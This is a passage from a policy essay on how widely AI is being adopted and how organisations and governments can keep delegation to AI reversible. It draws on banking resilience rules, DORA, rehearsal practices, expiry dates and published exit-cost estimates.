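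Anthropic also has little commercial reason to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that most of its proposals for slowing down depend on the whole industry taking part.

Ordinary firms are moving more slowly. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in eleven months. In Finland it rose by 17 percentage points in a year, which is fast for a national economy. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of American businesses paid for AI in September, but its data seem to come from customers of the payments company Ramp, who may not be typical. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

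Figures on public services are older and scarcer. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. In American health care and social assistance, which includes many private providers, the share of organisations using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and October 2026. The share grew slightly faster than in business as a whole, which is a little surprising because the field is so heavily regulated.

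In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and plan to test it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, such as code that either runs or fails, and open-ended work. Narayanan had argued in July that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

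The figures from Anthropic and from ordinary firms are compatible with this view. Programmers can test code within minutes, whereas a benefits office may wait years to learn that a refusal was wrong. Work that is hard to check will therefore probably pass to AI more slowly, but its errors would be harder to find after the handover.

Slow average adoption of AI protects only the organisations that adopt it slowly, because delegation becomes harder to reverse within each organisation separately. The organisations furthest ahead also supply the models that everyone else uses, so a hospital that adopts AI cautiously over twenty years could still depend on a company that reorganised itself around AI in two.

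### Keeping withdrawal possible

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience to deal with harm, but in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they call governments' record on it "underwhelming". They note that resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, while restricting an AI company may take only an order from the president.

Banking regulation provides the closest working example of rules that prepare for withdrawal. Since March 2022, British banks have had to list their most important services, such as making payments, and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the most disruption the service could suffer without causing intolerable harm. Banks must test whether they could stay within these tolerances in a severe but plausible emergency, and had until March 2025 to ensure they could. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which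 has applied since January 2025, requires tested plans for leaving technology suppliers that support critical services.

European financial firms surveyed by McKinsey in 2024 typically expected to spend €5 million to €15 million just on planning and coordinating their compliance with DORA. A failed move to a new computer system can cost far more. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved off the system of its former owner, Lloyds, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble reaching their accounts. TSB took until December to return to normal, and the episode cost it about £330 million.

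Evidence that the rules work is still limited. Nine large British banks and building societies reported at least 803 hours of computer failures between January 2023 and February 2025. These failures show how much was still going wrong three years after the rules began, though they don't prove that the rules failed, because the final deadline had not yet passed. The rules also let a bank plan to switch suppliers without employing anyone who could do the work by hand.

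A government that wanted to preserve human fallbacks would need to require them explicitly. Canada's directive on automated decisions comes close to doing this. It requires federal departments to have contingency plans or backup systems for the decisions that affect people most, but the backup can be another computer system.

At the benefits office, twelve extra caseworkers at £50,000 each would cost £600,000 a year. If they reduced the exit cost from £30 million to £15 million, they would pay for themselves as long as the annual chance of having to leave was above 4%. The caseworkers would also need regular practice on real claims.

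The Netherlands shows that a human fallback can work when the task is simple. In 2006 campaigners showed they could tamper with the voting machines used in most of the country. The government returned to paper ballots within three years, and polling staff again counted them by hand. Almost anyone can learn to count ballots in an evening, so the case is weaker evidence that caseworkers or surgeons could take back work delegated to AI.

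Rehearsals show whether a fallback still works. From around 2010, Netflix ran a program called Chaos Monkey, which switched off its servers at random during working hours so that engineers had to build a service that could survive losing them. In 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the computers it rented out, including 218 of Netflix's database servers. Twenty-two did not come back, but Netflix stayed up. This is good evidence for rehearsal, although other computers, rather than people, took over the work.

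The EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or something similar on high-risk systems, but it doesn't require users to practise working without them. A week's rehearsal each year would take up about 2% of the benefits office's working time, plus the time to clear the backlog. It would have to last long enough that staff couldn't just postpone difficult claims, as participants in the South Korean experiment did with their work. Rehearsals can also do harm, as when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of its backup power, so the office should start with a small share of its claims.

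A delegation with an expiry date ends unless the organisation decides to renew it. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to bring their most consequential uses of AI up to minimum standards. Agencies had to stop any use that fell short, unless an official granted a waiver. An expiry date would go further by requiring a new decision even when a system met the standards.

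Experience with expiring laws is mixed. In 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act gave sixteen surveillance powers an end date, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020 when Congress failed to agree on another extension. Reviews also take a lot of staff time, as British ministers found when they tried to let thousands of EU laws expire together. And an expiry date is of little use without a fallback, because if the benefits office has no caseworkers left when its software's authority runs out, Parliament will have to renew that authority whatever the review finds.

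Published estimates of exit cost would show whether that was happening. No government seems to require them for AI, but DORA makes banks record how hard each critical supplier would be to replace, whether they could take the work back, and what would happen if the service stopped. Banks' regulators receive these records, but the public doesn't. American nuclear operators must go further by estimating the cost of dismantling their reactors and setting aside money for it.

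Such estimates can be badly wrong. The expected cost of cleaning up Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, rose by almost 19% in five years, to £136 billion. But even a rough estimate would still have alerted the benefits office if it had risen from £1 million to £30 million in seven years, and an accountant could have produced one in perhaps a few weeks.

AI companies could publish something similar. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. The evaluators could estimate how long it would take before Anthropic could maintain its own code without Claude, which the three measures don't cover.

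Regulators would need to compare these estimates across organisations. In November 2025 European authorities used banks' records to identify 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial system, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A plan that works for one bank could fail if hundreds had to leave the same supplier at once. The benefits office's estimate of £30 million depends on finding about fifty people to hire, but if twenty offices dropped the same software in the same month, they would need about a thousand.
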